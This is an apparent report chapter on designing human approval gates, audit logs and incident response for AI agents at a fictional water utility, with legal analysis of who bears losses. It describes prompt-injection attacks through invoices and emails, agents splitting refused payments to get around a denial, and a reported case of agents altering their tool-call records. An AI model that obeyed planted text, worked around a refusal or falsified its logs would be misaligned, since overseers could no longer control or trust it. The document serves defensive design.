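Thirty seconds is realistic for a short request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports median times of 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much information the approver saw. Thirty seconds is far too short for a contract, but the utility can allow more time. At five minutes each, confirming the 12 acts would take an hour a day, while confirming all 400 would take more than 33 hours.

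### How closely people read the requests

Holding so few acts for confirmation saves time, and it also matters because people who answer many similar requests tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Research on web browsers shows that this isn't inevitable. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users in mid-2013. People ignored 7 to 23 percent of malware warnings, depending on the browser. Chrome users ignored 70.2 percent of warnings that the browser couldn't confirm a site's identity. The malware warnings were almost always right, whereas many identity warnings came from harmless mistakes in a site's setup. Firefox users ignored only 33 percent of identity warnings, partly because Firefox could remember an exception instead of asking again.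 Akhawe and Felt also found evidence that people pay less attention to warnings they see more often.

Requests from coding agents are much more frequent, and most concern harmless commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. A careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

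An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic, which developed the check, was explaining why it would replace most prompts, so the company had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own. Even so, the utility has reason for concern. Its approvers would see only a few requests a day, but the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands at the start of a session, before they had much time to tire.

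People who are careful in one task aren't necessarily careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, but the results give little support to the idea that reminding people about security will fix the problem.

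Some people turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and counted weak user review as a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had given too little information, with some cases in both groups. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

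The browser's malware warning also fills the page and appears only when the browser has detected a problem, while a coding agent's prompt looks the same whether the command is safe or disastrous. The utility's approval requests should therefore state why the act was held, for example "first payment to this account", and look different from everyday alerts. *The Fog of Warnings* found in three experiments that people who have learned to ignore ordinary notifications also start to ignore security warnings, unless the warnings look different or require a different response.

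The utility can test its own approvers the way Anthropic's vendor did. Once a week, the payment broker could send them a request with an obvious fault, such as an account number that differs from the one on the invoice, and block the payment even if they approve it. If approvers accept most of these requests, their review provides little protection, and the utility needs to change the approval screen, the workload or the people.

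### Seeing exactly what one signs

Even an attentive approver can't help if the screen shows a different action from the one the software will carry out. The security engineering principle "what you see is what you sign" requires the display to match exactly what the signature covers.

European payment rules apply this principle to online payments through a requirement called *dynamic linking*. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, summarize what it demands. The code that authorizes a payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both while approving, and any change to either must make the code invalid. A bank can tie the code to the payment by calculating it from the details:

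code = HMAC(secret key, amount | payee's account | one-time number)

Suppose the utility's finance manager approves a payment of 4,200 euros to an account ending 8812. If someone changes the account afterwards, the details no longer match, as with a signed instruction, and the bank refuses the payment. A plain six-digit code sent by text message isn't tied to a particular payment, so a thief who stole one could use it to approve a different payment.

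Linking the code to the payment isn't enough if the payer sees false details, as the February 21, 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit showed. Bybit kept a large reserve in a wallet that needed approval from at least three people, who used a website run by a supplier called Safe. Bybit reported that attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to get into Safe's systems, and that investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself.

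The attackers altered the website's code. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, the signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. CertiK's *Bybit incident technical analysis* cites Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, as saying that the website displayed a legitimate transaction while sending a malicious one to the signing device. The attackers collected three valid signatures and took about $1.46 billion. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft in history and compares it with earlier thefts from WazirX and Radiant Capital, in which attackers also targeted people and procedures instead of flaws in the code.

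Every signature at Bybit was genuine and covered the exact transaction that went through. The signers' hardware devices had received the real transaction, so the signers could have discovered the deception there, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit crypto theft* reports that they approved the transaction without checking its full details on the devices. Such a check can be difficult because wallets often show a complex transaction as long strings of letters and digits.

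At the utility, the payment broker should create the approval page from the instruction it is about to send to the bank. For large payments, the approver should also confirm in the bank's own app, which shows the payee and amount that the bank received. An attacker would then have to falsify two displays run by separate organizations.

### Why the agent shouldn't write the summary

A hostile invoice that causes an agent to request a payment can also distort the agent's description of that payment. An approver who relies on the description, even if it is clear and gives the background, is checking the agent's conclusion against the agent's own account of it.

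People are poor at detecting a compromised agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6 percent noticed that something was wrong, and in some scenarios experts did worse than non-experts. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and made it easy to check the facts.

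Kodathala and colleagues tested how much approval decisions depend on who writes the description of a request, using 15 language models as approvers. When the models saw the agent's own description, they caught 30 percent of attacks. When they saw a card that separate software had produced from the actual request, they caught 98 percent, but they also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The researchers make no claim about human approvers, who may behave differently from models.

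If the utility includes the agent's explanation, it should put the explanation in a separate box labelled as unverified. Everything else on the page should come from records that the agent can't edit.

### What helps an approver decide

A truthful request can still be hard to judge. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. An approver would have to know what went into the file to see that sending it breaks the user's rule.

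The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
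| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving people more facts clearly helped. The benefit of organizing those facts is less certain, because after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two screens could be anywhere from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers probably did better than busy staff would. Reviewing requests was their only task, and half the requests were bad, whereas weeks might pass at the utility without a bad one.

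The consequence statement also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, and an approver would see nothing unusual about the ones it missed.

Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, found a larger benefit from translating technical data into plain language. They showed 128 experienced users of cryptocurrency wallets either a standard wallet's display or a version that explained the same data. Users judged 67.9 percent of requests correctly with the standard display and 84.2 percent with the explanations. Approvals of a request for unlimited access to the user's tokens fell from 36.5 to 9.8 percent. Unlike the volunteers in the other experiment, these users also approved more of the safe requests when they had the explanations.

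However, the improved display included colored labels for high, medium and low risk, so some participants may have followed the labels without understanding the transaction. A real system wouldn't always label the risk correctly. The reported percentages also fit groups of 51 and 52 people better than the stated 64 per group, which suggests some answers are missing from the analysis.

In a separate survey of 50 wallet users by Qin and Duan, 78 percent said they check the amount and 71 percent the recipient, but few look at details such as the expiry time. The utility should therefore put the unusual facts next to the amount and the payee, where approvers will be looking. For the invented payment of 4,200 euros, the page might show this:

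| On the approval page | Where the broker gets it |
|---|---|
| Pay 4,200.00 euros to J. Marten, account ending 8812 | The instruction it will send to the bank |
| Waiting because the utility has never paid this account | Its own payment history |
| The account number came from an outside email received today | The label on the stored number |
| Nobody has confirmed the number by telephone | The supplier and payee file |
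| The claim is for crop damage at Mill Field, and an engineer has confirmed the work there | The engineers' job records |
| The bank may be unable to recover the money | A fixed text for first payments |

The third and fourth lines give the finance manager's next step, which is to ask someone to call Marten at a number that didn't come from the email. The page should have a "hold and check" button as well as buttons to approve and refuse. If the only options are to approve the payment or reject a farmer's claim, a manager with a minor doubt will probably approve.

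### One approver or two

The approver needs the authority to order the act and enough knowledge to notice a mistake. The finance manager can judge whether a payment fits the budget but may not know whether the utility's workers damaged a field. The engineer who supervised the work knows that but may not be allowed to spend the money. Nobody should approve an order they requested.

A second approver protects against a dishonest colleague, a person acting under threat and a stolen key. It should also catch some mistakes. If one person approves an unsafe request with probability *u*, and a second person decides independently and is equally careful, the chance that both approve it is

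u × u = u²

With the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, one person approved about 24 percent of unsafe requests and about 86 percent of legitimate ones. If two people had to approve each request, both would approve about 6 percent of unsafe requests but only about 74 percent of legitimate ones, so staff would have to deal with more wrongly refused payments.

Approvers rarely decide so independently. At Bybit, three people approved the theft because they all relied on the same false display. A fourth approver using the same website would probably have made no difference. People may also check less carefully when they know a colleague will check too.

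Anthropic's experiment offers some evidence that different reviewers overlook the same things. Of the 937 dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, people refused 137, or 14.6 percent. Of the 116 it let through, people refused only six, or 5.2 percent. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the automated check alone.

Two approvers are therefore most useful when they check different facts by different means. For a large payment to a new payee, the engineer could confirm from the site records that the utility owes the money, while the finance manager has someone verify the bank account by telephone. Each should answer before seeing the other's decision. The utility could require both approvals for first payments above 5,000 euros and for any change to the list of approvers. It could accept one approver for smaller first payments, and also for warnings about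 unsafe water, because those warnings can't wait for a second person.

### A channel that the agent can't use

Approval has to come through a device or route that the agent can't use. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the agent can both request a payment and approve it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that many current approval gates don't meet this requirement.

A reply of "yes" in the agent's own chat is a weak approval because it reaches the broker through the agent. Before choosing a channel, the utility should list every mailbox, chat account, browser and computer that its agent can read or operate, and exclude them all. It should update the list whenever somebody connects the agent to a new tool, because the tool may give the agent access to a channel that was previously safe.

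A dedicated phone or a hardware key is practical for the utility's few approvers. The broker sends the request directly to the approver's device, the approver signs it there, and the device sends the signed answer directly back. The agent learns only whether the act went ahead. The approver proves their identity with the same kind of key that staff use to sign instructions.

In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, confirming on a second device had no measurable benefit over confirming in a window controlled by trusted software on the agent's own computer. That result assumes the attacker can't take over the trusted software. The utility's agent opens files from strangers all day, so a separate phone is a cheap precaution in case an attack spreads from the agent to the computer.

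Approvals should expire and work only once, like signed instructions. Limiting an agent's requests is also worthwhile, because a person who is asked the same question 50 times may eventually say yes out of fatigue. The broker can merge duplicate requests and cap the number waiting for each person.

### Whether gates make agents too slow

Organizations use agents because they work quickly and at all hours, and requiring a person to confirm their actions gives up some of that advantage. Anthropic reports that business customers who replaced confirmation prompts with its automated check completed about 25 percent more code changes than those who didn't. The customers who switched may have been more productive anyway, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

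Most of that burden comes from asking a person to confirm every act. At the utility, the agent could carry out 388 of the 400 daily acts without asking, while the other 12 wait for approval. If requests arrived evenly and the finance manager checked them every two hours, a payment would wait an hour on average. That matters little for a compensation claim with 30 days to pay. A safety notice can't wait for the next check, so the request to approve it should set off an alarm on the approver's phone.

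It may also help to ask a person to approve a whole job instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. They may reject many plans because they want something different, not because the plans are dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. The finance manager could approve ten compensation payments at once if the list shows every payee and amount and the signature covers the whole list. Approving "this month's compensation payments" without seeing them would give the agent much broader permission.

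Organizations may still need people to confirm some instructions, even if an automated check catches far more dangerous commands than people do. The check in Anthropic's test had an advantage because the danger was visible in the command. A payment request doesn't show whether a farmer's field was really damaged, so somebody may have to call the farmer or look at the field. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. The sensible division is to use code for whatever it can verify and save people's attention for facts that no record contains.

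### When nobody answers

For payments and contracts, silence should count as a refusal. The broker can remind the approver after two hours, pass the request to a deputy after four, and cancel it at the end of the next working day. If the agent asks again, the broker should repeat all its checks.

The agent also mustn't get around an unanswered or refused request. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies them permission. That is useful if a file is locked and another copy is available, but not if the finance manager has refused a payment and the agent splits it in two. The broker should therefore hold any later request involving the same payee, account or claim until a person has dealt with it.

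Silence is much more dangerous when a laboratory has found bacteria in the water. The system should call everyone who can approve a warning at the same time. Suppose three people are on call and each has an 80 percent chance of answering within five minutes. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one answers is

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 percent

Calling the three people one after another, with five minutes for each, would take up to 15 minutes to reach the same probability. A mobile network failure could make all three unreachable at once, so at least one should also have a landline or sit in a staffed control room.

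If none of them answers within ten minutes, the system should call the duty officer at the regional health authority or emergency service, under an agreement made in advance. That service has staff awake at night and its own means of warning the public, and the officer could telephone the laboratory and decide whether to issue the warning. The utility could instead let the agent publish a prepared warning by itself, but then anyone who could forge a laboratory result and keep three phones busy could alarm the whole region.

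## Withdrawing a false official statement and settling who bears the loss

Some false notices and payments will get past every check, and the organization then has to limit the harm, find out what happened and settle who pays. Suppose a notice telling people not to drink the tap water appears on the fictional water utility's website at 10:12. A resident phones about it at 10:20, and nobody in the office knows about the notice. Someone may have copied a key, deceived the agent or tricked an approver, but staff can act before they know which.

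### The first hour

1. Stop the agent. The engineer on duty closes its access to the publishing program and the payment broker. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because whoever is steering it could tell it to continue. The engineer disconnects its machine from the network but leaves it running, since a shutdown would erase anything held only in memory.
2. Revoke its credentials and end open sessions. On some services, a new password doesn't log out an intruder who is already in. The engineer therefore logs every device out of the utility's accounts, cancels the agent's keys, and has the brokers refuse tokens that haven't expired. The engineer then tries the old credentials to make sure they fail, a test that would have exposed Cline's surviving token.
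3. Preserve the record. Staff copy the logs, the files and emails the agent read, and a screenshot of the notice to storage that the agent can't reach. They also ask the bank and the social media platforms to keep their own logs.
4. Correct the statement, first on a channel that the intruder doesn't control and then on every channel that carried it.
5. List every act the agent performed under the same grant of authority, and check each one.

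A second person should start the correction immediately, while the engineer works through the first three steps. That person must first find out whether the notice is false, because withdrawing a genuine warning could poison people. While the head of water quality calls the laboratory, the utility can publish a holding statement: "We are checking whether this morning's water notice is genuine. Please keep following it until we confirm." Even if the utility requires two managers to withdraw a water warning, one person can safely release this statement because it doesn't tell anyone to drink the water.

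The list in the fifth step can be long. If the intruder may have had control since 8:20, staff have two hours of activity to review. With one act every 72 seconds, that makes

7,200 ÷ 72 = 100 acts

Staff should check the payments first, because the bank may still be able to stop or recall a transfer made that morning. They should search the logs by the standing instruction behind the agent's tokens rather than by the agent's name, so that the results include whatever its sub-agents did.

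### The false Associated Press tweet

At 1:07 pm Eastern time on April 23, 2013, an intruder used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to the president. The Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell just under 1 percent, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, a broader index.

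*Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014), which models how opinions spread among investors, reports that share prices fell for a couple of minutes and recovered in about the same time. AP disclosed the breach within ten minutes and Twitter suspended the account after 15, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Much of the price movement may therefore have been over before AP's correction. The correction could reassure people who hadn't yet acted, but it couldn't return shares to anyone who had sold at the bottom.

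AP announced the hack from another account, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. But MPR News reports that AP also disabled its other Twitter accounts after the attack, which had followed attempts to steal staff passwords by email. After such an attack, an organization has reason to distrust every account that the same employees use, so its backup channel should be on a different service with different logins. For the utility, this could be the regional health authority's website, under an agreement that lets named staff request a correction by telephone.

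### Hawaii's 38 minutes

On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. An employee with genuine credentials had mistaken a drill for a real attack, chosen the live alert from a menu that also offered a test, and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

The state appointed a retired general to investigate. The timeline comes from his report, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018).

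| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert reaches phones, and staff confirm to a colleague that it is false |
| 8:09 | Staff tell the county authorities |
| 8:13 | Staff cancel the alert, which stops further deliveries but tells the public nothing |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Twitter that there is no missile threat |
| 8:26 | An official tries to call the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
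| 8:30 | FEMA agrees that the agency's planned correction meets the guidelines |
| 8:32 | The official logs in remotely to write the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, television and radio |

The agency knew the alert was false within about a minute. It took 38 minutes to withdraw it because the agency's 20-step checklist had no procedure for a false alert, and its software had no ready-made message for withdrawing one. Staff also wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA first. Only four minutes passed between their first attempted call and FEMA's answer, so the missing message probably caused more of the delay, although the mistaken belief may have kept staff from acting sooner.

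Oliveira found that the agency's planners had already identified the need for an "all clear" message. Staff had practised the checklist 26 times, but the January drill ended at the seventh step, with the alert sent and the doors locked. The utility should therefore write its withdrawal notices in advance and practise sending them. Someone other than the person who made the mistake should also be able to correct it. In Hawaii, the employee who made the mistake did not respond when told to cancel the alert, and a colleague took over the mouse.

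The agency's tweet reached only people who followed it or saw others repeat it, while the false alert had gone to phones throughout the state. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) testimony to senators, recommended correcting a false alert over the same systems that sent it, as well as by other means. Hawaii still controlled its alert system, so it could have corrected the message there at once. An organization that has lost control of an account has to use a second channel first and return to the original one once the intruder is out.

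McGinnis also concluded that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one employee thought the attack was real. Hawaii adopted a two-person rule afterwards. This is an argument against letting one person at the utility publish a water warning. But Hawaii had several officers on duty in one room, whereas the utility may have to wake people at home. It could require two people's approval during office hours and only one person's at night.

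### What the log must show

A log that records only "agent published notice, 10:12" doesn't reveal whose instruction the agent followed. Surapani and colleagues list what an organization should record about each act, and the utility could adapt their list like this:

| What the log records | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| The task the agent was working on, and who signed it | Who asked for the work |
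| The chain of delegations at that moment | Whether that person's authority covered the act |
| What the agent had read, and where it came from | Whether an outsider's text preceded the act |
| The exact request the agent made | What it tried to do |
| The policy check's decision, the rule behind it and any approval | Why the act went through |
| The reply from the bank, website or other service | What actually happened |

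With these records, the utility can tell apart causes that look the same from outside. If the website received a notice that isn't in the agent's log, someone probably copied a credential. If the notice is in the log and the agent had just read an email asking for it, the email probably deceived the agent, and staff should look for similar emails. If nobody asked for the notice and nothing the agent read suggested it, the agent probably made an error.

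An email that arrived before the notice may not have caused it. Investigators can test this by running the same task on a disconnected copy of the agent, with and without the email, and repeating each version several times because a model may respond differently each time. Even then, they may not be able to establish what the person who signed the task wanted, and Surapani and colleagues think better cryptography can't solve that problem.

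The agent must not be able to edit its own log. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. METR found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed. Hua and colleagues' own software records calls outside the model and computes a digest of all the records so far:

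hₙ = Hash(record 1, record 2, ..., record n)

It signs each new digest and sends it to the user. If someone later changes record 40, the log no longer matches the digest for that record or any later one. The utility could send its digests to its auditor. The digests would expose an alteration but couldn't restore the original, so the utility also needs a separate copy of the log. That copy will contain personal data and perhaps confidential emails, so few people should be able to read it.

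The law also requires some organizations to keep logs. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but Surapani and colleagues stress that whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, so an agent isn't high-risk merely because it works for a water utility.

### What recipients can check

While the organization investigates, people who receive a suspicious statement can check whether it also appears in a second official source. AP's false report never appeared on its news wire, which supplies stories to other media, so editors and traders with access to the wire had reason to doubt it. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* suggests that many investors instead relied on AP's reputation and the check mark on its account. A missing second notice is useful evidence only if the organization always publishes in both places and people know this.

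The utility can put its public key on its website and sign every notice, so that software at newsrooms and local authorities can automatically reject unsigned ones. This would expose a false post by an intruder who had taken over only the utility's social media account. Signatures wouldn't have caught Hawaii's false alert, because it came from the real system. McGinnis testified that the broadcasters and phone companies that relayed that alert had no discretion to question it.

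How long a recipient should wait before acting on a message depends on whether acting on a false one or delaying on a true one would do more harm. A resident who reads "do not drink the water" should stop drinking it and then check, but one who reads "the water is safe again" should check before drinking it. A supplier who gets an unusual order can call the utility at the number on file before shipping anything.

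### Apparent authority

If a supplier ships the goods before anyone withdraws the order, somebody has to pay for them. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, makes an organization responsible for acts it authorized. It can also bind an organization to an act it didn't authorize, through *apparent authority*. This arises when something the organization said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone is allowed to act for it. An impostor can't create apparent authority merely by claiming to have it.

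This rule is well settled for human representatives. If a company appoints a purchasing manager and privately forbids orders above 1,000 euros, a supplier who doesn't know about the limit can usually hold the company to an ordinary order for 2,000.

The rule can be applied to a hijacked AI agent only by analogy. Suppose the utility has told its 40 suppliers to treat the agent's orders as the utility's own. Text planted in an email then makes the agent order a 4,000-euro pump from one supplier, who delivers it. The supplier can argue that the utility presented the agent as its buyer and that nothing about the order looked wrong. The utility can reply that the order really came from a stranger, much like a forged signature, which ordinarily doesn't bind the person whose name is on it.

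A court would have to decide whether the agent was more like the disobedient manager or the forged signature. The manager seems the closer comparison here, because the order came from the utility's own system and only the utility could have screened the email. If a thief had copied the agent's key and sent the order from another computer, the order would look more like a forgery, although a court might still hold careless storage of the key against the utility.

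The supplier's argument is much weaker if the order is for 60,000 euros and the utility had announced a limit of 5,000, because relying on the order would then be unreasonable. It fails if supplier 31 planted the text, since the supplier would know that the utility hadn't chosen to buy the pump.

### Statutes on automated contracts

Legislatures settled some simpler questions long before language models existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can initiate an action or respond without a person's review. The West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction* confirms that two such programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of their actions.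 The utility therefore can't escape an order just because no employee read it.

The act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also anticipate programs that learn from experience, and they leave it to the courts to adapt the definition.

Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person", which includes acts of that person's software. Either side can prove or dispute this with any evidence. According to the comments, a business might need evidence of a security procedure to answer a claim that a hacker intervened. Supplier 31 would point to the valid signature on the order, and the utility would use its log to show that an outsider had steered the agent. Section 9 doesn't specify who wins when planted text causes a genuine agent to send an order.

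Section 10 is more definite about messages altered in transit. Suppose the utility and supplier 31 have agreed to check a digest on every order, and an order for 10 valves arrives as one for 100. If the utility followed the procedure and the supplier skipped a check that would have revealed the change, the utility can avoid the altered order. Section 10 wouldn't help if text had misled the agent before it wrote the order, because the order would arrive unchanged. The act also covers only dealings between two or more parties, so it doesn't settle responsibility for a false public warning.

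UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024. It was written with AI in mind and takes effect in a country only if that country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action by whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they didn't agree on one, it attributes the action to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. According to UNCITRAL's guide, this rule identifies the person behind an output but doesn't determine who is liable, and it leaves agency law in place.

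Article 8, which countries may leave out, comes closer to the problem of a hijacked agent. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if both of these conditions hold:

- The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

According to the guide, this covers interference by third parties. If the utility has bought one pump a year from supplier 31 and its agent orders 40, the supplier should probably have queried the order. If a hijacked agent orders one pump at the usual price, the second condition fails and the article doesn't protect the utility. The utility's prompt-injection defences might matter for the first condition, because a buyer that left its agent open to every incoming email would find it harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

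### Payments under Article 4A

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have enacted, has more detailed rules for business payments between US banks. Under New York's *Section 4-A-202. Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a payment order counts as the customer's if the customer authorized it or is bound by it under agency law.

An unauthorized order can also count as the customer's, but only if the bank and the customer had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith.

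Under the rule in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, the customer can still shift the loss back to the bank if it proves that the order didn't come, even indirectly, from someone it had entrusted with payments or security. It must also prove that the person responsible hadn't gained access to its payment equipment or obtained, from a source it controlled, information that helped break the security procedure. Whether the customer was at fault makes no difference.

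| Situation | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The customer authorized the order, or agency law binds it | Customer |
| Unauthorized, and the bank skipped the agreed procedure | Bank |
| Unauthorized, the bank followed a reasonable procedure, and the thief got in through the customer's systems | Customer |
| The same, but the customer proves that the thief got in some other way | Bank |

These rules are fairly easy to apply to a copied key. If the thief took it from the customer's computer and the bank did its checks, the customer usually bears the loss. The rules are harder to apply when someone deceives an agent. Suppose the utility banked in New York, and hidden text in an invoice made its agent order a payment of 4,900 dollars. The bank could argue that the utility authorized the payment by giving the agent power to pay bills. If that failed, it could argue that anyone who steers the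 agent has gained access to the utility's payment equipment. The utility could reply that emailing an invoice doesn't count as gaining access. The statute's wording doesn't clearly resolve this, so each side would have to argue by analogy to older kinds of fraud.

The utility can improve its position before any theft by putting its payment limits in its bank agreement. Article 4A requires the bank to obey a customer's written restrictions on which orders it accepts, provided the bank has agreed to them or had a reasonable chance to act on them. The bank can ignore limits that exist only in the utility's broker. If the limits are in the agreement and the bank pays 50,000 anyway, it loses the protection of having followed the procedure. The utility should also report theft quickly, because Article 4A requires customers to report unauthorized orders.

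### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A false statement can cause losses even without a contract or payment. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. Another page on the website ruled out applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused a refund.

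Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. He found that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost.

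The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada rests on negligent misrepresentation. Tribunal member Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and didn't take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. He also found that Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. Rivers didn't consider apparent authority, and Air Canada gave him no information about how the chatbot worked. Nobody had hijacked the chatbot. The ruling is a small-claims decision and doesn't bind courts.

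*Moffatt* therefore doesn't prove that an organization must pay for whatever its hijacked agent publishes. The ruling depends on a lack of reasonable care, so an organization with good safeguards might even cite it in its own defence. Suppose a café closes for a day because of the false notice on the utility's website. The owner could argue by analogy that the utility had a duty to its customers and had let its agent publish water warnings without a person's approval, and that a careful utility would have corrected the notice in ten minutes instead of three hours. The utility could answer that an intruder deceived it despite reasonable precautions. *Moffatt* supports the owner's claim that the utility had a duty, but it doesn't settle whether the utility took reasonable care.

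### Dividing the loss in advance

The American statutes and UNCITRAL's model law all give weight to procedures the parties agreed on beforehand. The utility can therefore remove much of the uncertainty with a few rules in its supplier contracts. An order would bind the utility only if it had a valid signature and was under 5,000 euros, and a supplier would have to call before filling a larger one. The contract should also cover an order that passes both checks but came from a hijacked agent. The utility might accept the supplier's delivery costs in return for the right to send the goods back.

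*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a set of standard terms for such contracts, still being drafted at the European Law Institute (ELI). The institute has not approved the May draft, and organizations that use it as a starting point should have a lawyer adapt it.

The utility can't expect to recover much from the company that supplies its model. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the utility pays 1,500 euros a month, the cap is 18,000 euros, less than an attacker could take in one day under the utility's payment limits.

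Hua and colleagues propose that agent suppliers instead deposit money in advance, which is paid out when a log proves that the agent broke a specified rule. A supplier that fails to produce a matching log within three days would automatically lose the claim. Their prototype handles only rules that a program can check, and it wrongly reported violations in about 7 percent of cases. It could compensate the utility for a payment to a forbidden account, but not the café owner for a day's lost business.
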